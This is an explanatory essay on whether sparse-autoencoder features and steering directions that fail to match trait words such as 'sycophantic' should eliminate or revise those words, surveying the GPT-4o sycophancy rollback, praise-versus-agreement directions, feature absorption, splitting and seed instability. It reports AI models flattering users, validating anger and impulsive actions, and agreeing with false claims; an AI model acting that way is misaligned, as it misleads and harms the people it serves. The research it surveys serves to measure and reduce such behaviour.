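# Whether mismatched features should eliminate or revise trait words for language models

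## Trait words, features and the question between them

Trait words are everyday words for lasting tendencies, such as "honest", "malicious" or "sycophantic". They belong to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires, emotions and traits. People now also apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as do the companies that build the models and the researchers who test them. Researchers have also found ways to break a model's internal activity into small units called features. These features often don't match the trait words. One word can correspond to several features, and one feature to several words. The dispute is over whether to drop the words when this happens, redefine them, or go on using them much as before.

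On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot was praising virtually any idea a user put to it, and many people had started to speak of "AI sycophancy". OpenAI adopted the term, and its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), applied the term to a wider range of behaviour, saying that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

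Later that year Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked inside several other models, whose internals are public. They found one internal direction for agreeing with a user's false claim and another for praising the user. They could turn each behaviour up or down with little effect on the other, so the users' single word, "sycophancy", covered at least two behaviours.

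The word "sycophancy" was already loose before anyone looked inside a model, though. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects the dictionary entries. Merriam-Webster defines a sycophant as "a servile self-seeking flatterer", and the Cambridge entry describes insincere praise of rich or powerful people, usually to get some advantage. Both definitions include a motive, but researchers who study language models mostly leave it out, a change in meaning that did not depend on features. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in what a model writes and assume nothing about intent, which most experiments cannot observe.

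### Activations, directions and steering

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers (thousands in a large model) for the text so far. An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a line in that space along which some property may vary, so that texts with more of the property lie further along it.

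The simplest way to find a direction starts from labelled examples. Someone collects answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not, records the activation for each at the same layer, takes the average of each pile and subtracts:

w = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Researchers call w a difference-in-means direction. In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. Two answers that praise the user have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1). Two plain answers have (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The first mean minus the second gives w = (3, −1). An answer's score is found by multiplying its activation by w, number by number, and adding the products. The praising answers score 8 and 14 and the plain ones 2 and 0, so a cutoff of 5 would sort them correctly.

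A good score shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model makes any use of it when it writes. To test that, researchers turn to steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model produces its answer:

h' = h + a·w

Here h is the original activation, h' is the altered one, and a is a number the experimenter picks. A positive a should increase the behaviour, and a negative a should reduce it. In the invented example, a = 1 moves the average plain answer, (1, 2), to the average praising one, (4, 1).

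In OLMo-3, an open model, the directions computed for traits carry information specific to those traits, and their effects are not just what any hard enough push would produce. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests this by also steering with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels, at the same layer and strength. The effects of both controls stayed near zero, and those of the real directions were three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score, while the real direction raised it by 42.5 points.

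Steering experiments cannot show that a trait is one thing, because someone has already used the trait word to label the examples. Suppose half the examples labelled "sycophantic" consist of praise and half of agreement with false claims. Their mean is the average of the two halves, so the steering direction w is the average of a praise direction and an agreement direction. Steering along w may well produce more of both, and the experimenter will report a working "sycophancy direction".

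### Features

Dictionary learning does without the labels. It takes activations from a very large number of texts and looks for a large set of directions such that each activation is roughly a sum of only a few of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write it like this:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i·d_i

The activation is x (the same kind of object as h above), and b is a list of numbers that stays the same for every text. Each d_i is the direction of one feature, with length one, and f_i is the strength of that feature on this text. The strengths are never negative, and on any one text nearly all of them are zero. For example, if an answer opens with "What a brilliant question" and goes on to explain the tides, its activation might be b, plus 3 times a praise direction, plus 2 times a direction for the sea and the moon, with thousands of other features at zero.

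The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that computes the strengths from the activation, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths. It is trained to rebuild accurately with few active features, and this trade-off can itself split or merge features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as active on a text when f_i is above zero and, like many papers, calls features "latents".

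Researchers use a dictionary of features instead of individual neurons because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. If so, the dictionary needs more features than the model has neurons. For activations of 512 numbers, they trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

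Features come without names. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is active, propose a description and then test it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) lays out the tests using the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature should be active whenever the bridge comes up, in any wording or language. It should be strongest only then, and not for bridges or landmarks in general. Steering with it should also change what the model writes, and it did. The steered model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

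Beckmann and Queloz also warn that not every feature will match a human concept. A model learns whatever distinctions help it predict the next token, and dictionary learning isn't designed to recover the words people use to describe character, so we should expect some mismatch between features and trait words.

It is harder to decide how far features should override trait words. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, although they found similar features in different models and took that as a sign that features are more than a convenient description. Leask and colleagues argue that the size of a feature dictionary is a subjective choice, and dictionaries of different sizes yield different features. If so, when a word and a feature don't match, the problem could lie with the feature.

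### Split, merge and cross-cut

One can compare a trait word with a feature by marking two sets in a collection of texts, those the word applies to and those on which the feature is active. A word splits when several features each cover part of its set. A feature merges words when its set includes the sets of two or more words. A word and a feature cross-cut when their sets overlap and neither contains the other.

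Suppose readers label 40 of a model's 100 answers sycophantic. Feature A is active on 25 of the 40 and feature B on the other 15, and neither is active anywhere else. Together they split "sycophantic", perhaps into praise and agreement, which reading the answers could show. Feature C is active on all 40 and on 30 others that readers call polite, so it merges "sycophantic" with "polite". Feature D is active on 20 of the 40 and 20 of the other 60, so it cross-cuts "sycophantic".

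| Feature | Active on the 40 sycophantic answers | Active on the other 60 | Sycophantic share of its active answers | Relation to the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 100% | split, with B |
| B | 15 | 0 | 100% | split, with A |
| C | 40 | 30 | 57% | merge with "polite" |
| D | 20 | 20 | 50% | cross-cut |

These patterns count against the word to different degrees. A and B together identify sycophantic answers perfectly, since an answer is sycophantic exactly when one of the two is active. C catches every sycophantic answer but needs a second signal to exclude the polite ones. D is nearly useless as a guide, because 50% of the answers where it is active are sycophantic, compared with 40% of all answers. If every feature related to the behaviour were like D, and no combination of them did better, there would be a serious case against the word. A single feature like D proves very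 little, because a dictionary of 100,000 features will contain many that overlap with any given word by chance.

These working definitions won't fit real data exactly. A feature counts as active even when its strength is barely above zero, and readers disagree about which answers are sycophantic. A feature active on 39 of the 40 sycophantic answers and on one merely polite answer would strictly be a cross-cut, so in practice the definitions have to allow a few exceptions. They also cover only when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output.

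Difference-in-means directions fit the scheme less well, because their scores have no natural zero and someone has to choose a cutoff. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a split in this looser sense. They had labelled praise and agreement separately from the outset, and the models turned out to represent the two separately as well.

### Three conclusions, and what hangs on the choice

Eliminating a trait word means concluding that it names nothing in the model and that people should drop it, much as eliminative materialists say of "belief" and "desire". Revising it means concluding that people should keep the word but redefine it, divide it or join it with another. On the coarser-level reading, the word is already a sound description of a pattern made up of many features.

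A trait word can be revised without evidence from inside a model. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the answer moves towards that cue, and independent judgement suffers as a result. Under this definition, warmth alone no longer counts as sycophancy, and an answer can be sycophantic without any factual error. The argument for the definition is based on how people have used and measured the word.

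The choice between these views affects how a training result is interpreted. Suppose a company trains the model from the earlier example against sycophancy. Of its 100 answers, the 25 with feature A are gone afterwards and the 15 with feature B remain, so the sycophancy score has dropped from 40 to 15. On the coarser-level reading, the model has simply become much less sycophantic. On the revising view, the company has removed one trait and left another unchanged, and it should publish two numbers. An eliminativist would accept the count of answers but say that it never measured any tendency of the model.

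Real sycophancy scores show a similar problem, which is visible without a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI has said that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. But Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 remains substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended personal advice that measures validation of the user, indirectness and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. They also found that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

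Experts do not agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They mostly accepted open flattery as sycophancy, but they were split over softening feedback and avoiding criticism.

A trainer who treats sycophancy as a single trait can also do damage. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that pushing against "sycophancy" in general may suppress agreement with users who are right, or may fix one kind and leave the rest. The same group's later paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), notes that a model can contradict a user and still praise them far too much. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) adds that two models with equal scores may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. Regulators and lawyers have the same problem.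 Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* includes a list of questions for companies that puts excessive agreement, flattery and the mirroring of users' views under the one word, so a company could answer truthfully about agreement and leave its reader with the wrong idea about flattery.

Still, the GPT-4o episode gives some reason not to discard the broad word too quickly. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the behavioural tests it did run generally looked good. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The people who caught the problem relied on a rough everyday sense of what a flatterer sounds like, without features or a benchmark.

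## How dictionary learning itself splits and merges features

Some mismatches between features and trait words come from the sparse autoencoder and say little about the language model. They follow from what the training minimises, which for each activation x is a sum of two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i

x̂ is the rebuilt activation, made from the strengths f_i and directions d_i of the dictionary formula. The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ increases the penalty on active features. The directions must keep length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

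Leask and colleagues write the second term more generally because autoencoder designs differ. Some penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. Others, known as TopK autoencoders, have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each text.

No term in the loss measures meaning. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that only the first term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The penalty is a proxy for interpretability, on the theory that people can more easily understand an activation made of a few parts. They often can, but a dictionary can also lower the penalty in ways that make its features harder to match with anything.

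### Absorption

Suppose a model represents a general property p, such as flattery, and a specific property c, flattery of the user's poems, as perpendicular unit vectors. Property c never occurs without p. Of 100 flattering texts, 60 have only p, so their activation is p, and 40 have both, so their activation is p + c.

The dictionary a human would want has one feature for p and one for c. Another two-feature dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty. It keeps the feature for p but replaces the feature for c with a combined feature pointing along (p + c)/√2, where dividing by √2 brings the length back to one. The combined feature alone, at strength √2 (about 1.414), rebuilds p + c exactly.

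| Dictionary | 60 texts with p alone | 40 texts with both | Summed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for p, one for c | 60 × 1 | 40 × (1 + 1) | 60 + 80 = 140 |
| One feature for p, one combined | 60 × 1 | 40 × 1.414 | 60 + 56.6 = 116.6 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every text perfectly, so the second has the lower loss for any λ above zero. The second also scores lower if we count active features instead of adding their strengths, with 100 against 140 for the first. But in the second dictionary, the p feature is inactive on 40% of the texts that have p.

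A researcher who looked only at when the features are active would see the flattering texts split cleanly between two features, one active on 60 texts and the other on the remaining 40, and might conclude that the model has two separate kinds of flattery. By construction, the model has one direction for flattery, present at full strength in all 100 texts. The directions of the two features show that they share something, because their cosine similarity is 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

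Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and produced it deliberately. They built artificial activations from four properties whose directions were at right angles, then trained a dictionary of four features on them. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made the second property occur only alongside the first, still in 5% of activations overall. The first feature stopped activating whenever the second property was present, and the second feature's direction became a sum of the two properties' directions. The other two features did not change. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that in such toy studies, ordinary dictionaries generally find the true properties in favourable cases, but fail through absorption and splitting once some properties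 contain others.

The same thing happens in real models. Chanin and colleagues tested spelling because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it activated on every S word and nothing else. It did not activate on the word "short", but a feature for that specific word did.

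That feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found from labelled examples, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the main feature was on other S words, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers switched it off, the model lost much of its preference for the correct letter over other letters. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the S direction on "short" as it did on other S words, but in the dictionary that direction was part of a different feature.

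Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, several hundred in all. They warn that it matters most when someone needs a feature to track a behaviour completely, such as bias or deception. Their evidence is about spelling, and the amount of absorption for a trait word could be larger or smaller. It would be harder to notice, because everyone agrees that "short" starts with S, while a case that a sycophancy feature misses could just as well be one on which labellers disagree.

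They also found that how well a feature matches its letter depends on how sparse the dictionary is. Letter features in very sparse dictionaries were seldom wrong but missed many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries caught more words but were wrong more often. A feature that covers part of a category at one setting can therefore include things outside the category at another, even though the model has not changed.

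### When merging is cheaper

The penalty can also push the other way. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when a dictionary does better with one shared feature than with several specific ones. They consider a family of specific properties with directions

u_i = v + α·r_i

where v is the direction the whole family shares, r_i is what is peculiar to member i, and α says how large the peculiar part is. All these directions, v and the r_i, have length one and lie at right angles to one another. The penalty here is λ for each active feature.

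Suppose a text has k members of the family at once. A dictionary with a feature for each member rebuilds the activation exactly and pays λk. A dictionary with a single feature for v pays λ once, but loses the peculiar parts, which adds α²k to the squared error. The shared feature is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²·k/(k − 1)

As an invented example, let the family consist of praise, agreement and reassurance, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4. In answers that combine two of them, separate features give a loss of 0.8, lower than the shared feature's 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. In answers that combine all three, separate features give 1.2 and the shared feature gives 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15. On a collection of answers of the second kind, a dictionary with one "pleasing the user" feature would therefore have the lower loss, and it would merge the three words. The language model would still represent the differences between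 them, and a lower λ would bring back the separate features.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although it is nearly the reverse of the spelling case, since here the specific features disappear into the general one. Their formula matched simulated data in all 30 settings they tried, with errors of at most about 5%. That check mostly confirms the arithmetic, because it compares the same two dictionaries as the formula. In a harder test, which trained real TopK autoencoders on the simulated data, the switch came within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 members, the trained dictionaries kept both a shared feature and some individual ones.

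### Larger dictionaries

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that one feature can divide into several as a dictionary grows, which they called feature splitting. A smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, for digits and for base64 that encodes plain text. The researchers also conjectured that a large enough dictionary might arrive at the model's "true features". If it did, the number of features belonging to a trait word would be a fact about the model.

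Leask and colleagues tested that hope. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not break down further). Their argument against completeness rests on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. If it rose, the feature duplicated information already in the dictionary and worked better as a replacement for an old feature.

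Most features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary lowered the error. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them was for the phrase "make sure". So when a larger dictionary has more features near a trait word, some may be pieces of an old feature and others may represent something the smaller dictionary didn't capture.

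Larger dictionaries also combine properties that can occur independently. In the flattery example, the combined feature worked because c never occurred without p. If c could occur alone, the dictionary would need a third feature for that case, and a large dictionary has room for one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of coloured shapes. Giving each of three colours and three shapes its own feature takes six features, two of which are active on each picture. A dictionary with room for nine can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active on each picture. If the colour and shape directions have length one and are at right angles, the summed strength per picture falls from 2 to 1.41.

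A big enough dictionary might have separate features for flattery about poems, code and business plans, but none for the general trait of flattery. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) similarly object that treating every pairing of a word with a position in the sentence as a separate concept makes the number of concepts grow very large and hides how they are related.

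To find out whether features break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions that a first one had learned from GPT-2. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 units, with an average of four active per feature. The Albert Einstein feature broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's units and tried to pick that feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

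Many features in large dictionaries are therefore not atomic. However, they break down only partially, since the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The meta-SAE's own units were learned with the same kind of loss, so they shouldn't be taken for atoms either. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied two models, did not find canonical units with any method they tried, and are unsure whether such units exist.

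### Splits that follow no distinction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found splits that, unlike the base64 split, do not follow a distinction people can recognise. They had GPT-2 Small finish sentences like "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a key to", where the right answer is "Ann". The model represents, among other things, whether the recipient comes first or second in the opening clause. This variable has only two values, but dictionaries trained on such sentences spread it over ten or more features, which have no clear meaning and are each active on a small, mostly separate group of sentences.

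The researchers call this over-splitting and reproduced it with artificial activations drawn from two round clouds of points. The ideal dictionary for this data would seem to have two features, one per cloud, but a dictionary with many features and suitably chosen random directions reached a lower loss. This holds for any penalty strength, even with unlimited data. Makelov and colleagues add that such a split need not be a failure of the autoencoder. The two-valued attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of what the model is doing, in which case that description differs from the one people need.

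A related problem arises for feature manifolds, which are properties that vary continuously in more than one dimension. The simplest is a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, up to dozens of them, with each feature covering a shorter arc. If kinds of flattery shade into one another like the colours on a colour wheel, a dictionary might divide them into 8 features or 24, depending on how many it had available.

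Michaud and colleagues also calculate what this does to the rest of the dictionary. Let the i-th most common property occur with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss remaining on a property after n features be proportional to n^−β. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the merging formula.) If β is smaller than α, a dictionary of N features finds a number of distinct properties proportional to

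N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, doubling the size of the dictionary multiplies the number of properties it finds by only about 1.66, and the other new features divide properties it had already found more finely. In one simulation, with a single manifold among ordinary properties, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million properties.

Nobody has measured α or β for a real model, so it is not known whether real dictionaries behave like this. There is some reason to doubt it, because the autoencoders stopped gaining from extra features much sooner when the artificial points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle. A trait that varied only in strength, along a single direction, would not need to be split into several features, since one feature can represent any strength.

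### Different seeds

Even with the size, the penalty and the data fixed, the result depends on chance, because training starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed, then matched their features one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions that read from the activation or those that write to it, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both comparisons.

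For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, these two and seven trained later, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in no other.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the second dictionary responded to odd characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might never have found the citation feature.

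The amount of overlap depends on how the dictionaries are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more of it after longer training and less in larger dictionaries. Autoencoders that penalise the summed strength of feature activations were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of that older type had reported over 90% shared features. The strict pairing may also exaggerate the difference in content, since a feature whose information is spread over three features in the other dictionary counts as unshared. Even then, the feature counts would differ, with one in the first dictionary and three in the second.

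### What newer designs repair

Several designs try to keep general features whole. The best known is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025. As Martin-Linares and Ling describe it, one dictionary contains a series of smaller ones. Each smaller dictionary consists of the first features, up to a set number, and must rebuild the activation without the later ones.

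The flattery example shows why this should work. Suppose the smallest dictionary has one feature, for p. If that feature is inactive on the 40 texts with both properties, the smallest dictionary cannot reconstruct any part of them, and its squared error on each rises from 1 to 2. Turning the feature off on those texts no longer reduces the summed strength without increasing the error, so at moderate values of λ the p feature stays active on all 100 texts.

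Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B showed substantially less absorption, splitting and combining of features than other designs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and reconstructed activations about as well. However, some redundant and combined features remain, and different runs still produce different features.

Protecting the general feature may also cause the dictionary to lose specific ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the first feature is fixed to the shared direction v, the penalty at which the specific features drop out falls from α²k/(k − 1) to α², or from 0.375 to 0.25 in the earlier example with three behaviours. At λ = 0.3, a Matryoshka dictionary would then keep the general feature but lose the separate features for praise, agreement and reassurance, which an ordinary dictionary would keep. They confirmed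 the shift only on simulated data, and the calculation assumes that the first feature settles on v. On squared error alone, the best single direction for the 100 flattery texts leans about 27 degrees from p towards c, because 40 of the texts contain c.

Martin-Linares and Ling propose a way to reduce the instability between runs. They train a Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 features, keep the few that contribute most to the model's next-token predictions, and start again with those as a fixed core. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, they had a core of 197 features. This does not show that independent runs would converge on the same 197, because each round started with the reading directions of the previous core already in place. A feature only had to remain useful to stay in the core, without being found again.

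### What a count of features can show

One team might report that "sycophantic" corresponds to three features in a model, while another reports eleven in the same model. Both can be right about their own dictionaries, because the number depends on the dictionary's size, sparsity penalty, design and random seed. Training can also split a single direction in the model into several features. A count of features per trait word is therefore not enough on its own to show that the word should be eliminated or revised.

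A dictionary can also have no feature for a property that affects the model's output, because something slightly larger occupies the same activations. Makelov and colleagues examined a part of GPT-2 Small that carries two names, the giver's and the receiver's. Removing either name from the activation affected the model's answer about equally. The dictionaries found features for individual receivers, whose directions were slightly longer, but few for givers. When the researchers shrank the receivers' part of the activation, features for givers began to appear.

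In all these cases the information is still in the activations. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples identified first letters better than any of the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested. Makelov and colleagues could change who came first in GPT-2's representation of the sentence, an attribute the dictionaries had split over ten features, by swapping one direction, computed from labels, for another. More than 80% of the model's answers then matched those it gave when they replaced the whole activation.

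Some divisions are easy to recognise as real differences in the text. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. A classifier that used both did much better than one that used either alone. They do not regard such a split as a problem, and it hardly counts against the category "starts with L". Other divisions persist when researchers change the dictionary's size or retrain it, and those deserve more weight than a division seen once.

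A split's persistence across runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a split that lowers the loss will tend to come back in every run that uses the same loss. Makelov and colleagues found that their meaningless position features resembled each other across seeds and training sets more than chance would explain. Repeating a run with a new seed rules out an accident of the starting point, but ruling out an effect of the penalty requires changing the penalty or using a method that has none.

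Researchers can learn more from steering if they test both features. If two features stand for unrelated behaviours, steering with either should not change the other behaviour. Under absorption, steering with one feature can affect both behaviours. In the flattery example, the combined feature points partly along p, so steering with it would increase flattery in general as well as flattery of poems. Zhang and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind in Pythia 160M, where the dictionary had separate entries for a category, such as fruit, and its members. Adding the direction of either the category or one of its members raised the score of the category word by the same median amount.

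Interventions also help show which features relate to word meanings. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that only about a quarter of the features in dictionaries for two Gemma-2 models push the output towards a coherent group of words. They compared pairs of comparable features, one with a coherent group and one without. Switching off the feature with a coherent group changed the score of its top word more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The other three quarters of features may have meanings that single words do not reveal, or functions inside the model that no everyday word describes.

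The effect of intervening on a feature can depend on the dictionary it comes from. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the simplest features, those that respond to a single word, across different families of dictionaries for the same model. In some families, deleting a word's feature did lasting damage to the model's prediction of that word. In another, LlamaScope, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training recipe explains the difference. They argue that more complicated features are probably at least as unstable, but they have not tested this.

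The division that Vennemeyer and colleagues found between praise and agreement is better supported. It held up under steering, and they found it without a dictionary, so neither dictionary size nor a sparsity penalty can have produced it.

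## Sycophancy, a trait word that divides in some models

### Agreement and praise

A single answer can both agree with a user and flatter them, so to compare the two inside a model Vennemeyer and colleagues had to vary one while holding the other fixed. They built short exchanges in which a user makes a claim and the model answers, then sorted the answers by whether they matched the claim and whether they were true. If the question is 18 − 12, the grid looks like this:

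| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement (both give 6) | Sycophantic agreement (both give 5) |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement (user gives 5, model gives 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user gives 6, model gives 5) |

Praise has its own label, applied whenever the answer flatters the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not it also agrees with them. The researchers introduced the user as a professor, for example of mathematics at Caltech, so that calling them brilliant over a problem like 18 − 12 would always be excessive. They did not otherwise try to separate deserved praise from undeserved.

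A model may repeat a false claim because it lacks the right answer, so the researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model had to assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best one and produce it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. The questions came from nine datasets, one on arithmetic with 8,000 exchanges and eight on facts with about 4,000 each. The factual datasets cover cities and their countries, the meanings of Spanish words, negated versions of both, larger-than and smaller-than comparisons, common claims and counterfactual claims. The five models range from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B, and all were trained as chat assistants.

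For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer, using the activation at the end of the answer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovers from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stays below 0.2 at every layer. The other four models show the same pattern. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier mistook 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements for genuine ones in the early layers and 749 in the late layers.

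This separation is a little surprising because genuine and sycophantic agreement look alike in text, but it may have a mundane explanation. The activation is taken from the end of the answer, when the model has already processed a true statement in one case and a false one in the other. A representation of whether the statement is true could therefore separate the two cases without any representation of deference. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

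They then steered with each direction and measured all three behaviours. They calculated selectivity by dividing the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in either of the others, counting any side effect below one percentage point as one point. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering for sycophantic agreement changed it by 16.6 points and the other behaviours by at most 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering for praise changed it by 38.8 points and the other behaviours by up to 7.9. Across the three models they steered, the target moved by at least 3 points with a selectivity of at least 3 in between 11% and 63% of layers, depending on the behaviour and model.

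These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreeing with the user would give the same results. Steering it up could only add agreement with false claims, since the model already agreed with all the true ones, and steering it down could only remove agreement with true claims.

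Two other results count against that single direction. Steering for one behaviour still worked after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from its own. They also steered Qwen3-30B, without the knowledge filter, on questions from TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions. The unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering for sycophantic agreement raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by only 0.1. Genuine agreement had room to rise, because steering with its own direction took it to 9.1%. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem to be separate, but the effects are small.

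A third test, SYCON-Bench, has users press a false assumption over several turns. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model give way 0.26 turns sooner, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. The two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals).

The split between praise and agreement does not have the same problem, since sycophantic agreement started near zero and could have risen when the researchers steered for praise. But their measure of praise is weak. They had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective and ran a classifier on the result, which is very different from an assistant overpraising someone's business plan. Neither TruthfulQA nor SYCON-Bench tests praise.

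*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) provides a partial independent check. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics and called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. For example, the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts had an overlap of 0.15, where 1 is complete overlap. This was about half the overlap between two random halves of the data (0.32). However, nearly all the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter rather than the kind of agreement.

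Buchan also steered with one direction, computed by contrasting all agreement with all disagreement. This cut sycophantic agreement by 89% but also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Vennemeyer and colleagues had warned of this side effect.

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

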